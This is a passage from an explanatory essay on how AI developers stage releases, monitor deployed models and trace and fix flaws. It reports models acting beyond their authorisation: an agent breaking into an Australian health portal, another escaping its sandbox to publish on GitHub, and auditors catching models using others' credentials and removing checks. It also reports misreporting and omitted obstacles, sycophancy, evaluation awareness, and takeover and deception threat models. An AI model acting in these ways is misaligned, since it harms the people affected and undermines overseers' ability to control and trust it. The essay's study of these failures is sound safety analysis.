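- Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a launch, even when the evidence is a proxy or a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates get an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try the model before launch and comment on it.
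- Feedback from users gives heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.
- The company announces even subtle updates and lists their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be minor.

It also planned to let users choose among several default personalities. This would help people who dislike flattery but could harm those who enjoy it.

A slower release would probably not have caught the flaw. OpenAI had already given the model to a small share of users, with favourable results, and another month at that share with the same measurements would have produced more of the same. After the full release, many people complained in public. Those complaints might have taken much longer to appear if the model had stayed at 1% of users.

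### When users approve of the flaw

The worse model can win an A/B test scored on approval even if the test is run correctly. Suppose users approve of 80% of the old version's replies. In a fifth of conversations, users want an opinion on their own plan or work. The new version flatters them, and approval in those conversations rises to 90%. In the rest, it is slightly less accurate, and approval falls to 79%. Out of 1,000 rated replies, the old version gets 800 thumbs-up and the new one gets 812 (180 + 632).

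With about 17,000 ratings of each version, the developer would have an 80% chance of finding that the new version is significantly better. A larger test would make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion, because the test measures the wrong thing. The harm from flattery, such as someone going ahead with a bad business plan, tends to come later, when no one is asking for a rating.

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train GPT-4o, then used them again as one of the measures in the A/B test. If training teaches a model to collect thumbs-up by flattering people, flattery will also raise its score in a test that counts thumbs-up, so the test is hardly an independent check on the training. OpenAI also looked at side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, but flattery could plausibly improve both.

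The developer can address this by measuring the flaw itself in both groups and using that measurement to decide whether to stop the release. This needs little data if the flaw is common. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sycophantic replies from 5% to 6%, the developer would have to grade about 8,150 replies from each version. In the worked example, 1% of users would supply that many in about 12 minutes. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because several replies to the same person provide less information than replies to different people. OpenAI said that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. The data was certainly there, so the signals seem to have been missing because nobody had added them.

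### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, OpenAI called off a launch because of a behavioural problem. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but on 28 September, after internal tests, it said it would not.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, discussed the results for GPT-6.1 Astra with the Wall Street Journal. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model had become worse in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, at times turning to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the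 bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work.

GPT-6.1 Astra was better in other respects. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, it wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, handled complex jobs by itself and was less prone to "laziness", which means stopping before the work is done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and getting it to persist when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but that improvement evidently didn't carry over to GPT-6.1 Astra.

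An A/B test scored on user approval might well have favoured GPT-6.1 Astra. Users who get back finished work with a confident report are likely to be pleased, and may never learn that the agent used a service it shouldn't have or left something out of the report. The tests that stopped the release checked what the model did and whether it reported this honestly.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, outside experts mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that people debated it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information doesn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, was glad a company would stop a release but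 wanted independent oversight of how it makes such choices. He also warned that testing can't reveal everything a model might do in a new situation, so developers need ways to detect and stop an agent that oversteps after release. Denis Newman-Griffis, of the University of Sheffield, called the halt a small step and said governments should set enforceable limits.

Barez's concern about oversight became more pressing with the next model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card, which says that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling, Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. This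 sounds similar to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, though it may be much milder. Outsiders can't easily tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed or whether the standard changed.

The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test scores are weaker evidence for releasing it, and it is more important to monitor closely how it behaves with its first users.

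Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that both models became available on the same day to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, and to software developers who build on them. The staging applied instead to a version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests, which OpenAI planned to offer at launch only to a small, separately approved group. This restriction limits deliberate misuse but doesn't reduce the number of people who encounter a fault in ordinary work, such as the model leaving an obstacle out of a report.

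### When the first users are unlike the rest

A common objection to staged release is that the first users differ from the public, so an absence of problems among them may be weak evidence about wider use. OpenAI concedes that its own staff's use reflects researchers' workflows and may not generalise. Volunteers tend to be people who like trying new software, and even a launch to paying customers leaves out users of the free version.

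The difference can make a flaw much harder to notice in staff use. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations about personal troubles and nowhere else. If these make up 1% of staff conversations and 10% of public ones, the fault will occur in 1 of every 100,000 staff conversations and 1 of every 10,000 public ones.

If the developer knows what people use the model for, it can correct for this by weighting:

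public rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where each w is a topic's share of public use and each r is the failure rate that the developer measured for that topic among its first users. In the example, 10% of 1 in 1,000 gives the right answer, 1 in 10,000. But the measurement needs enough conversations on each topic. With 10,000 staff conversations a day, only 100 would be about personal troubles, and the fault would appear about once in ten days. If staff never discussed personal troubles with the model, no weighting could recover the rate. The developer would have to recruit testers who do.

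Picking the small share of users at random removes most of the difference, which is a good reason not to skip that stage. But a random sample of current users can't include people who will arrive because the new model can do something the current one can't, and they may use it quite differently.

Internal use can also hide flaws because safeguards that block an agent's bad actions prevent the developer from seeing how the agent would have behaved without them. OpenAI acknowledges this, and adds that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. If customers run the agent with weaker safeguards, its record among staff will make it look safer than it is.

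OpenAI supplements observation with deployment simulation, so that a change in users or tasks isn't mistaken for a change in the model. It also gives "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to look for misbehaviour by altering a task, watching the model's response and adapting the next attempt. Such audits have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. An audit can show that people outside the first group could encounter a fault, but not how often they will, because the auditor searches for misbehaviour and ordinary users mostly don't.

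Data from the first users can also help a developer judge its tests. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about how they were being graded obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. Models that scored better on the tests still tended to do better in real use. If that holds generally, a developer can use such tests to rank models but should measure the actual failure rate in the early stages of a release.

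Random selection doesn't help with faults that arise between agents. Baronchelli points out that testing each agent alone can't always predict how agents will behave together, because the size of the group can change the outcome. A small release also makes such faults much rarer. If 1% of agents run the new model and agents meet at random, only one encounter in 10,000 will involve two copies of it. A fault that needs two copies, and that would occur 1,000 times a day after full release, would occur once every ten days at the 1% stage. If users reported 1 case in 100, the first report would take a little under three years on average.

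A staged release is more likely to reveal faults in how copies of a model interact if the early users deal with each other. A developer could give the new model to every employee of a few companies instead of to 1% of users everywhere, so that copies inside each company interact about as often as they would after full release. This sample would be less varied, and it could still miss a fault that needs thousands of agents, because a few companies might not run that many.

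## Tracing a flaw found in use and checking the fix

A staged release limits how many people encounter a flaw, but someone still has to notice it, trace the cause and correct it without breaking something else. Developers have published detailed accounts of several such cases since 2025, and in most of them users gave the first warning.

### Where warnings come from

User complaints cover every kind of use, but those caused by a new flaw are mixed with the usual ones. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first complaints about a fall in Claude's quality that August were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. If a service gets about 1,000 complaints a day, give or take 100, a fault that adds 50 won't stand out on any one day, though a month's average would show it if nothing else had changed. People also don't complain about flaws they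 enjoy, such as GPT-4o's flattery, or flaws they can't see, such as an agent leaving an obstacle out of its report.

Developers can also have models analyse production traffic. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic system that groups and summarises millions of conversations with Claude, so that staff can spot patterns without reading what individuals wrote. Anthropic has used it to find spam operations spread over several accounts, and uses it to look for unexpected problems around events such as elections. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how an attacker could extract private information from Clio, notes that the system protects privacy by dropping small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations. At that threshold, a flaw would have to appear in about one in 20,000 conversations to reach 50 cases in a sample of a million. Clio also groups conversations by their general content,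 so a fault scattered across homework, shopping and tax questions might never form its own group.

Staff can describe a fault precisely and help colleagues reproduce it, but they may not be running the same software as the public. When users complained about Claude Code in 2026, engineers struggled to reproduce a bug, partly because of an experiment that ran only inside Anthropic. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic promised that more employees would use the exact public version.

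Outside researchers bring languages and professional knowledge that a developer's own testers may lack, but they often don't know where to report what they find. Longpre (2025), in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, said that people who discover a flaw tend to keep quiet, email a single company or post it on social media. Researchers who report conventional security holes usually have legal protection and may earn a reward, but neither was generally available for other AI flaws at the time.

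Longpre, Zhu and colleagues examined 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts for *FLARE-AI* (2026). Only 3 of the 12 allow anonymous reports. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields, but most identify the model only by name. A developer also needs the version, the product through which the person used it, and sometimes the country. Organisations that receive a report don't pass it on by default, even when the flaw affects several companies' models. The researchers built a form that can send one report to several developers and incident databases. Even a perfect report shows only that a flaw exists, so the developer has to use its own traffic to work out how common the flaw is.

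Incident reports describe events that have already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy, so they come late and leave out near misses and gradual effects on users that don't show up as a single event. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that in late 2026 a British parliamentary committee listed the lack of mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses among ten critical weaknesses in the country's safeguards. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found that organisations also share too little information about incidents and have trouble keeping logs across many servers.

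### Goblins

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins in its answers asked to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% since GPT-5.1 launched. The model was using the creatures in metaphors. One "little goblin" in an answer is harmless, and OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming.

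After the launch of GPT-5.4 in March 2026, staff and users noticed a bigger increase, and this time OpenAI traced it to one of ChatGPT's selectable personalities. The system prompt for the "Nerdy" personality told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it. OpenAI reasoned that the word would have been spread more evenly if the model had merely picked up an internet trend.

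The system prompt explained only part of this. To find the other causes, staff used Codex to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and looked at how each reward signal had scored them. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to favour the creature answers in 76.2% of the datasets, compared with about half if the words had no effect on its scores.

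OpenAI had applied this reward only to Nerdy answers, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in other answers. The researchers found that use of the words rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, though from a much lower starting rate without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the answers where training rewarded it to the others.

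Reused training data probably helped the goblin habit spread. Developers often use a model's answers from reinforcement learning as examples in supervised fine-tuning. If some of the highly rated answers mention goblins, fine-tuning makes the model mention them more often, and some of its new answers become examples for later training. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", as well as unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The evidence for the faulty reward is good, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that shows how much the reused data added, such as training otherwise identical models with and without it.

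OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they began testing it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction forbids the model to talk about goblins, pigeons or any other animal or creature unless it is clearly relevant.

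Developers start training one model while people are still finding flaws in the last, so a slow investigation can let a flaw pass to the next generation. OpenAI found the cause of the goblin mentions about four months after it first counted them. If it had looked into the 175% rise straight away, it might have been able to clean GPT-5.5's training data in time, though it hasn't said when that training began. The delay did little harm in this case, but the mechanism isn't specific to goblins. A reward that slightly favoured overconfident reports from agents could presumably spread overconfidence the same way, and people would be less likely to mention it because they wouldn't find it as funny.

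### Model, server or product

The goblins came from the model's training. Answers can also get worse because the computers that run the model introduce errors (a serving fault) or because the product changes, such as with a new system prompt or default setting. Users usually can't tell which of these caused a problem.

A developer can trace a flaw to the model, the servers or the product by changing one layer at a time. It can run the same prompts through the same model on different servers, and if only some servers give bad answers, the model is not the cause. It can also send the prompts directly to the model, bypassing the product. If the answers improve, the cause is probably in the product. A fault that persists on every server and without the product is most likely in the model. Dates also help, because a model that hasn't been updated doesn't suddenly get worse.

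Anthropic's two postmortems cover six causes of complaint. The first three were serving faults and the other three were product changes.

| Cause | What users could notice | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to servers set up for very long inputs | Worse answers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Misconfigured servers | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
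| Compiler bug affecting the choice of words | Erratic quality | 25 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model | 10 to 18 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted at every turn | Forgetfulness, repetition | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to write less | Worse code | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

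Complaints began in early August 2025, and Anthropic opened its investigation late that month. Its evaluations had not picked up the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Small faults are also hard to detect in an average score, and the routing error at first affected only 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If the model normally got 90% of test questions right, but only 70% on the wrong servers, its average score would fall by 0.16 percentage points. Chance alone typically moves a score on 3,000 questions by about half a point.

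On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. On the same assumptions, that rate would have lowered the score by 3.2 points, which is easy to see if the tests run on the servers that handle users' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

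Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first one, so some people got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong. This made the complaints confusing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic's privacy rules also made the faults harder to reproduce, because they restrict engineers' access to conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback.

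The compiler bug was the hardest to pin down. Its effects depended on which operations had run just before and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A few failed attempts to reproduce such a fault are therefore weak evidence that it is absent. If it affects 1 in 100 requests, an engineer needs about 300 clean attempts to rule it out with 95% confidence.

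In 2026, Anthropic quickly established that direct access to its models was unaffected, which pointed to Claude Code and two related products. Finding the causes still took weeks, because each change affected different users at different times and together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic had deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort after its tests showed that this made answers slightly less intelligent but much faster, and it misjudged which of these its users would value more.

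The deleted reasoning was caused by a bug in Claude Code. The program was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour, but it kept doing so on every later turn, so Claude continued working while forgetting why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by staff. Engineers investigating the bug took more than a week to find and confirm its cause. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code again, and Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the company doesn't say how many false alarms the newer model would raise on ordinary changes.

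These are a developer's accounts of its own mistakes, and the 2026 account followed weeks in which Anthropic had seemed to blame users. But they are unusually specific, and they show why a complaint is much more useful when it records the product, version and date.

### The Australian portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent found a way into the non-public side of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and evaluating the experimental model, which lacked the safeguards of its public products and was not intended for release, so no user was in a position to complain. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (IT-Online, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model got into the portal after it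 had trouble finding the figures. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records.

OpenAI learned of this only because the attack on Hugging Face in July prompted it to review past training and evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed an address that the agency responsible for Medicare uses for public tip-offs. Staff noticed the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

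The government's systems had also missed the break-in, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would look into why. Since OpenAI could reconstruct the event in August, the records must have existed all along, but nobody had examined them for this kind of behaviour. The company says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff at once.

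A little evidence supports that claim. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that after adding real-time monitoring, OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government sites.

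The 29 days between discovery and notification are harder to excuse than the 54 days before discovery, because during that time the hole in the portal presumably stayed open to anyone else who found it. OpenAI apologised for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its first notice was inaccurate despite the delay. The email said the review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but OpenAI's later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, as saying it is "better to inform, even with partial information".

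Australia may soon make incident reporting compulsory, though the law has not yet changed. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the government announced in November that developers of the most advanced models would have to report incidents promptly, and a parliamentary committee then recommended clear deadlines.

### Choosing a fix

A developer that knows about a flaw can tell the model to behave differently, block the bad behaviour with a filter, go back to an earlier version or retrain the model. The speeds below are rough.

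| Fix | Speed | Main side effect | Does it remove the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the system prompt | Hours | May change unrelated behaviour | No, unless an instruction was the cause |
| Filter on answers or actions | Days | Blocks some harmless ones | No |
| Rollback | Hours to days | Loses the new version's improvements | Only if the cause lies in what the developer reversed |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | May create new flaws | Yes, if the developer has found the cause |

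Adding an instruction to the prompt is the easiest fix to apply, but its effects are the easiest to underestimate. Opus 4.7 wrote at great length, so in April 2026 Anthropic instructed it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Together with other prompt changes, this instruction made Claude Code worse at programming. An instruction also leaves the underlying tendency in place. For users who want the goblins back, OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without its instruction not to mention them.

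A filter has the same weakness as a grader. If the flaw is rare, even a small error rate makes the filter block far more good answers than harmful ones. Restricting what an agent can reach avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on recognising bad behaviour. After the Australian case, OpenAI cut off live internet access in the affected research environments and gave its models stored copies of web pages instead. This makes another break-in from those environments much less likely, but it may not remove a model's tendency to attempt one.

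Rollback works best on serving faults and product changes, because a recent change is usually the cause. Anthropic stopped the stray characters by rolling back. For a flaw in the model, as with GPT-4o's sycophancy, a rollback protects users immediately but leaves the faulty reward or data in the training process, where it can affect the next model. A rollback also requires an earlier version without the flaw. To remove the extra goblins this way, OpenAI would have had to return to a model older than GPT-5.1 and lose several generations of improvement.

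Retraining is the only one of the four that changes what the model itself tends to do, and it works only if the developer has found the right cause. A partial diagnosis could mislead. Retiring the Nerdy personality reduced goblin mentions in GPT-5.4, which might have looked like a cure. But mentions rose in GPT-5.5, which had no such personality, so the habit was also coming from somewhere else. It makes sense to start with a fast fix to protect users and keep it until a retrained model behaves well without it.

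### Checking that it worked

To show that a fix works, a developer needs a test that the flawed version fails and the corrected version passes. Anthropic suspected that the compiler bug had affected Sonnet 4, could not reproduce it there, and reversed the change anyway. This was a sensible precaution, but without a failing test, nobody can say whether it helped Sonnet 4's users.

The rarer a flaw was before a fix, the more responses a developer needs to test to show that the fix worked. Suppose the flaw occurred in 30 of every 100,000 responses. To show with 95% confidence that the fix had cut this at least tenfold, the developer would need about 100,000 ordinary responses with no failures. Prompts that often trigger the flaw would allow a much smaller test. If the old model fails on 10% of those prompts, 300 responses from the new model with no failures would support a tenfold cut, though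 only for prompts of that kind.

Some test cases should be new to whoever designed the fix and should include variations on the flaw. For example, a team that counted only mentions of goblins and gremlins would have missed mentions of raccoons. The developer should also run the test with any instruction or filter used in the fix switched off. If the flaw comes back, the fix has only hidden it, and users will see it again if the instruction or filter is later removed.

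Checking that nothing else broke is harder because the damage could be anywhere. Anthropic tested its length limit for several weeks and saw no decline. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines of the system prompt one at a time (ablation), and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Detecting small drops takes many answers. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 67% between two separate sets of answers, each set needs about 3,800. Giving both versions the same questions reduces the number needed.

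Running many evaluations raises the chance of a false alarm. If a fix changes nothing and a developer runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a change. When a test shows a change, the best response is to repeat it with new questions, because ignoring the result or abandoning the fix could be a mistake.

A fix can also expose an older fault. In December 2024, Anthropic found that one of its systems occasionally dropped the most probable next token, and it added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a compiler bug, which now began to affect users. The bug sometimes caused a fast method for finding the most probable tokens to return completely wrong results. Anthropic eventually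 replaced that method with an exact calculation, accepting a small loss of speed. Before removing an old workaround, engineers should test every type of hardware that runs the model for the symptom the workaround was meant to prevent.

The last step is to check the fix in real use. A drop in complaints is weak evidence that the fix worked, because unhappy users may have left or the announcement may have reassured them. Anthropic now plans to gradually release changes that could reduce quality, with a waiting period to watch for problems. An A/B test of the fix gives better evidence but leaves some users with the flaw during the test, which is acceptable if the flaw is harmless, such as a habit of mentioning goblins. If the flaw is dangerous, the developer should correct it for everyone at once and settle for comparing its rate before and after, using the same grader for both.

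## Which flaws can be corrected before release

OpenAI began removing the goblins, and Anthropic began repairing its servers, only after users had encountered the faults. Testing each model for longer before release would let developers correct some flaws before users encounter them, but for others, extra months of testing would achieve almost nothing.

### The argument from exposure

The case against relying on extra time has four steps:

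1. Some flaws appear only after a great deal of exposure.
2. An unreleased model gets little exposure, and holding it back for a few more months adds little.
3. Developers therefore discover these flaws after release, and start correcting them when people have already met them.
4. The number of chances to correct such flaws therefore depends on how long models are in use. If AI progress is slow because developers keep models in the laboratory, the extra years contain fewer corrections than the calendar suggests.

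Suppose a team runs 10,000 realistic conversations a day with a model that fails once in every 10 million conversations. The team has a 17% chance of seeing a failure within six months and a 31% chance within a year. If the developer then releases the model and people have 100 million conversations a day with it, the failure happens about ten times on the first day, because that day has as many conversations as 27 years of the team's testing.

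### When more time helps

The example assumes that the team can't test any faster. For flaws that appear in replies to ordinary requests, a developer can speed up testing by using more computing power to replay past conversations. Calculator hacking reached a rate of about 35 in 100,000 responses in GPT-5.4. At that rate, a replay of 10,000 conversations would have a 97% chance of containing a case. The developer could find it without releasing the model or delaying release for months, though replay can't measure failures much rarer than 1 in 200,000.

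Other flaws, such as effects on loneliness, appear only when real people or outside systems respond to the model. A simulated attacker, for instance, may not try what a real one would. More computing power does little to reveal these flaws, and delaying release also does little unless the developer uses the time to run a trial with volunteers. If a harm takes a year of use to develop, the trial has to last at least a year, however many people take part.

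Delaying a release helps most when researchers lack time or attention. OpenAI could probably have added a sycophancy test to GPT-4o's release process in a few weeks, since its staff were already studying the problem. The records of the break-in at the Australian health portal existed all along. In both cases, though, delay would have helped only if someone had been assigned to look.

Attention also limits how many flaws developers correct after release. Anthropic took 30 days to fix its routing error, and OpenAI took about four months to trace the cause of the goblins, although users were already encountering both faults. A developer with more people reading complaints and tracing causes would correct more flaws from the same amount of use.

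The fourth step also fails to distinguish slow progress due to long private testing from slow progress while models are in use. If two developers each produce one new model a year, one might test it for nine months and have it in use for three, while the other tests for three months and has it in use for nine. Both would find the common flaws within days of release, but only the second could observe an effect on users that takes six months to develop. The argument therefore counts against long private testing but not against slow progress in general, because if models improve slowly while people keep using them, each level of capability gets more exposure before the next arrives.

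### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI bases its policy on a similar argument. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, OpenAI explained that it used to expect a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. If that were right, developers could prepare only by rehearsing for it and treating weaker systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

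This is the reasoning behind iterative deployment, the policy of releasing successive models gradually and correcting them based on what is learned from their use. OpenAI says the policy also gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit sooner. But it acknowledges that some future models may carry risks that outweigh their benefits. It might then test those models in secure settings, restrict them to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed without releasing the AI itself.

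The best evidence for the policy is OpenAI's experience with its long-running model. The company wrote in July 2026 that "we were able to find and address gaps before expanding access". That seems fair, but OpenAI found those gaps by deploying the model to a few monitored employees. This experience supports small, supervised steps much better than it supports releasing a model to the public to learn from it.

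One incident from that deployment also shows the limits of a pause. The model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a method that improved the result significantly. It had been told to post results only on Slack, but it followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to submit them publicly on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then published the method. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

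Nobody was hurt, and the benchmark probably benefited. If the model had published a customer's data, closing the submission would not have helped either.

### Critics of learning from use

The policy statement drew criticism within days, and Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, collected several objections. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, disputed the company's account of GPT-2, a 2019 model that it first withheld out of concern about misuse. OpenAI now attributed that caution to its old belief in sudden jumps. Brundage replied that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, which is iterative deployment. He worried that the new account set up a burden of proof that required overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before people acted, and "otherwise, just keep shipping".

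Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, objected that gradual release may expose the public to harmful behaviour before developers have dealt with it. He called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Less than two months later, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, which is a reasonable example of what he meant.

Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's systems would differ so little from one another. There is some evidence against him on capability. GPT-5 scored 150.0 and GPT-5.1 scored 149.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of language model performance from the research organisation Epoch AI.

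But behaviour can change a lot even when capability hardly changes. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and so did the first sharp rise in goblins. GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its authorisation. A developer that relied on small capability steps to limit surprises would have been wrong both times. Trager's condition should apply to changes in training, such as new reward signals, and outsiders can't see those.

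### Failures that allow no second try

In the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that people won't get a chance to learn from a failure with sufficiently powerful AI. He says they have to get alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, right on the "first critical try" at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a failure at that level would kill everyone.

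Yudkowsky accepts that developers can first gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, and he thinks that with unlimited retries, people would find working methods within a hundred years. But he sees two obstacles. Developers have limited time, since he expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. Lessons from safe systems also may not carry over to dangerous ones, because problems that appear at high capability may not show up earlier, or may come back after a first patch seemed to remove them.

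Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that deliberately behaves better in order to deceive its developers. Lacking better information, he supposes that about half of all alignment problems would appear only after this one. Developers could try to provoke the later problems early and study them, but he suggests this could be hard, because they would have to forecast all the problems, succeed in provoking them, and find solutions that still work on the real versions.

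Evaluation awareness may be a mild, early problem related to the deception he describes. If so, one such problem appeared while models were weak enough for developers to study it. But by his reasoning many others may not have appeared yet, and evaluation awareness has already made tests less informative.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) argues in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that having no second try is alarming only if failure is fairly likely. Sipping from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, because a drinker who swallows poison won't learn from the mistake, but nobody worries because poison is very unlikely. People also sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by working first in safer settings that are similar enough to teach them what they need. Carlsmith thinks the real worry is that this may be impossible with AI, particularly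 if AI systems actively work against attempts to find out what motivates them, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

He also asks whether a first critical try has to happen at all. He ties it to a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying, and distinguishes four ways AI systems could have one:

- A single AI could take over alone. Carlsmith thinks people should aim to prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one system.
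- Several AIs could take over by coordinating. This is harder to prevent, because people may need some powerful AIs to restrain others, and those AIs could cooperate.
- Many AIs could seek power within a short period without coordinating, for instance during a war. Cutting off communication between them wouldn't prevent this.
- Many AIs could seek power over a long period. This is easier to avoid than the short version, because people have time to notice and correct each case.

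The last possibility is the closest to the flaws that developers deal with now, and ordinary monitoring and rollback would help against it. *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on Anthropic's alignment blog, proposes a similar strategy for early AGI. It makes a top priority of safeguards that let developers change course if they find that they have built or even deployed a misaligned model. The strategy depends on catching the problem in time, so it works best when harm builds up slowly.

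Yudkowsky and Carlsmith disagree mainly about how much developers can learn from safe failures. For present-day models, developers have some evidence that they can learn a fair amount, since OpenAI's models that did better on tests also tended to do better in real use. Nobody has such evidence for models far more capable than people.

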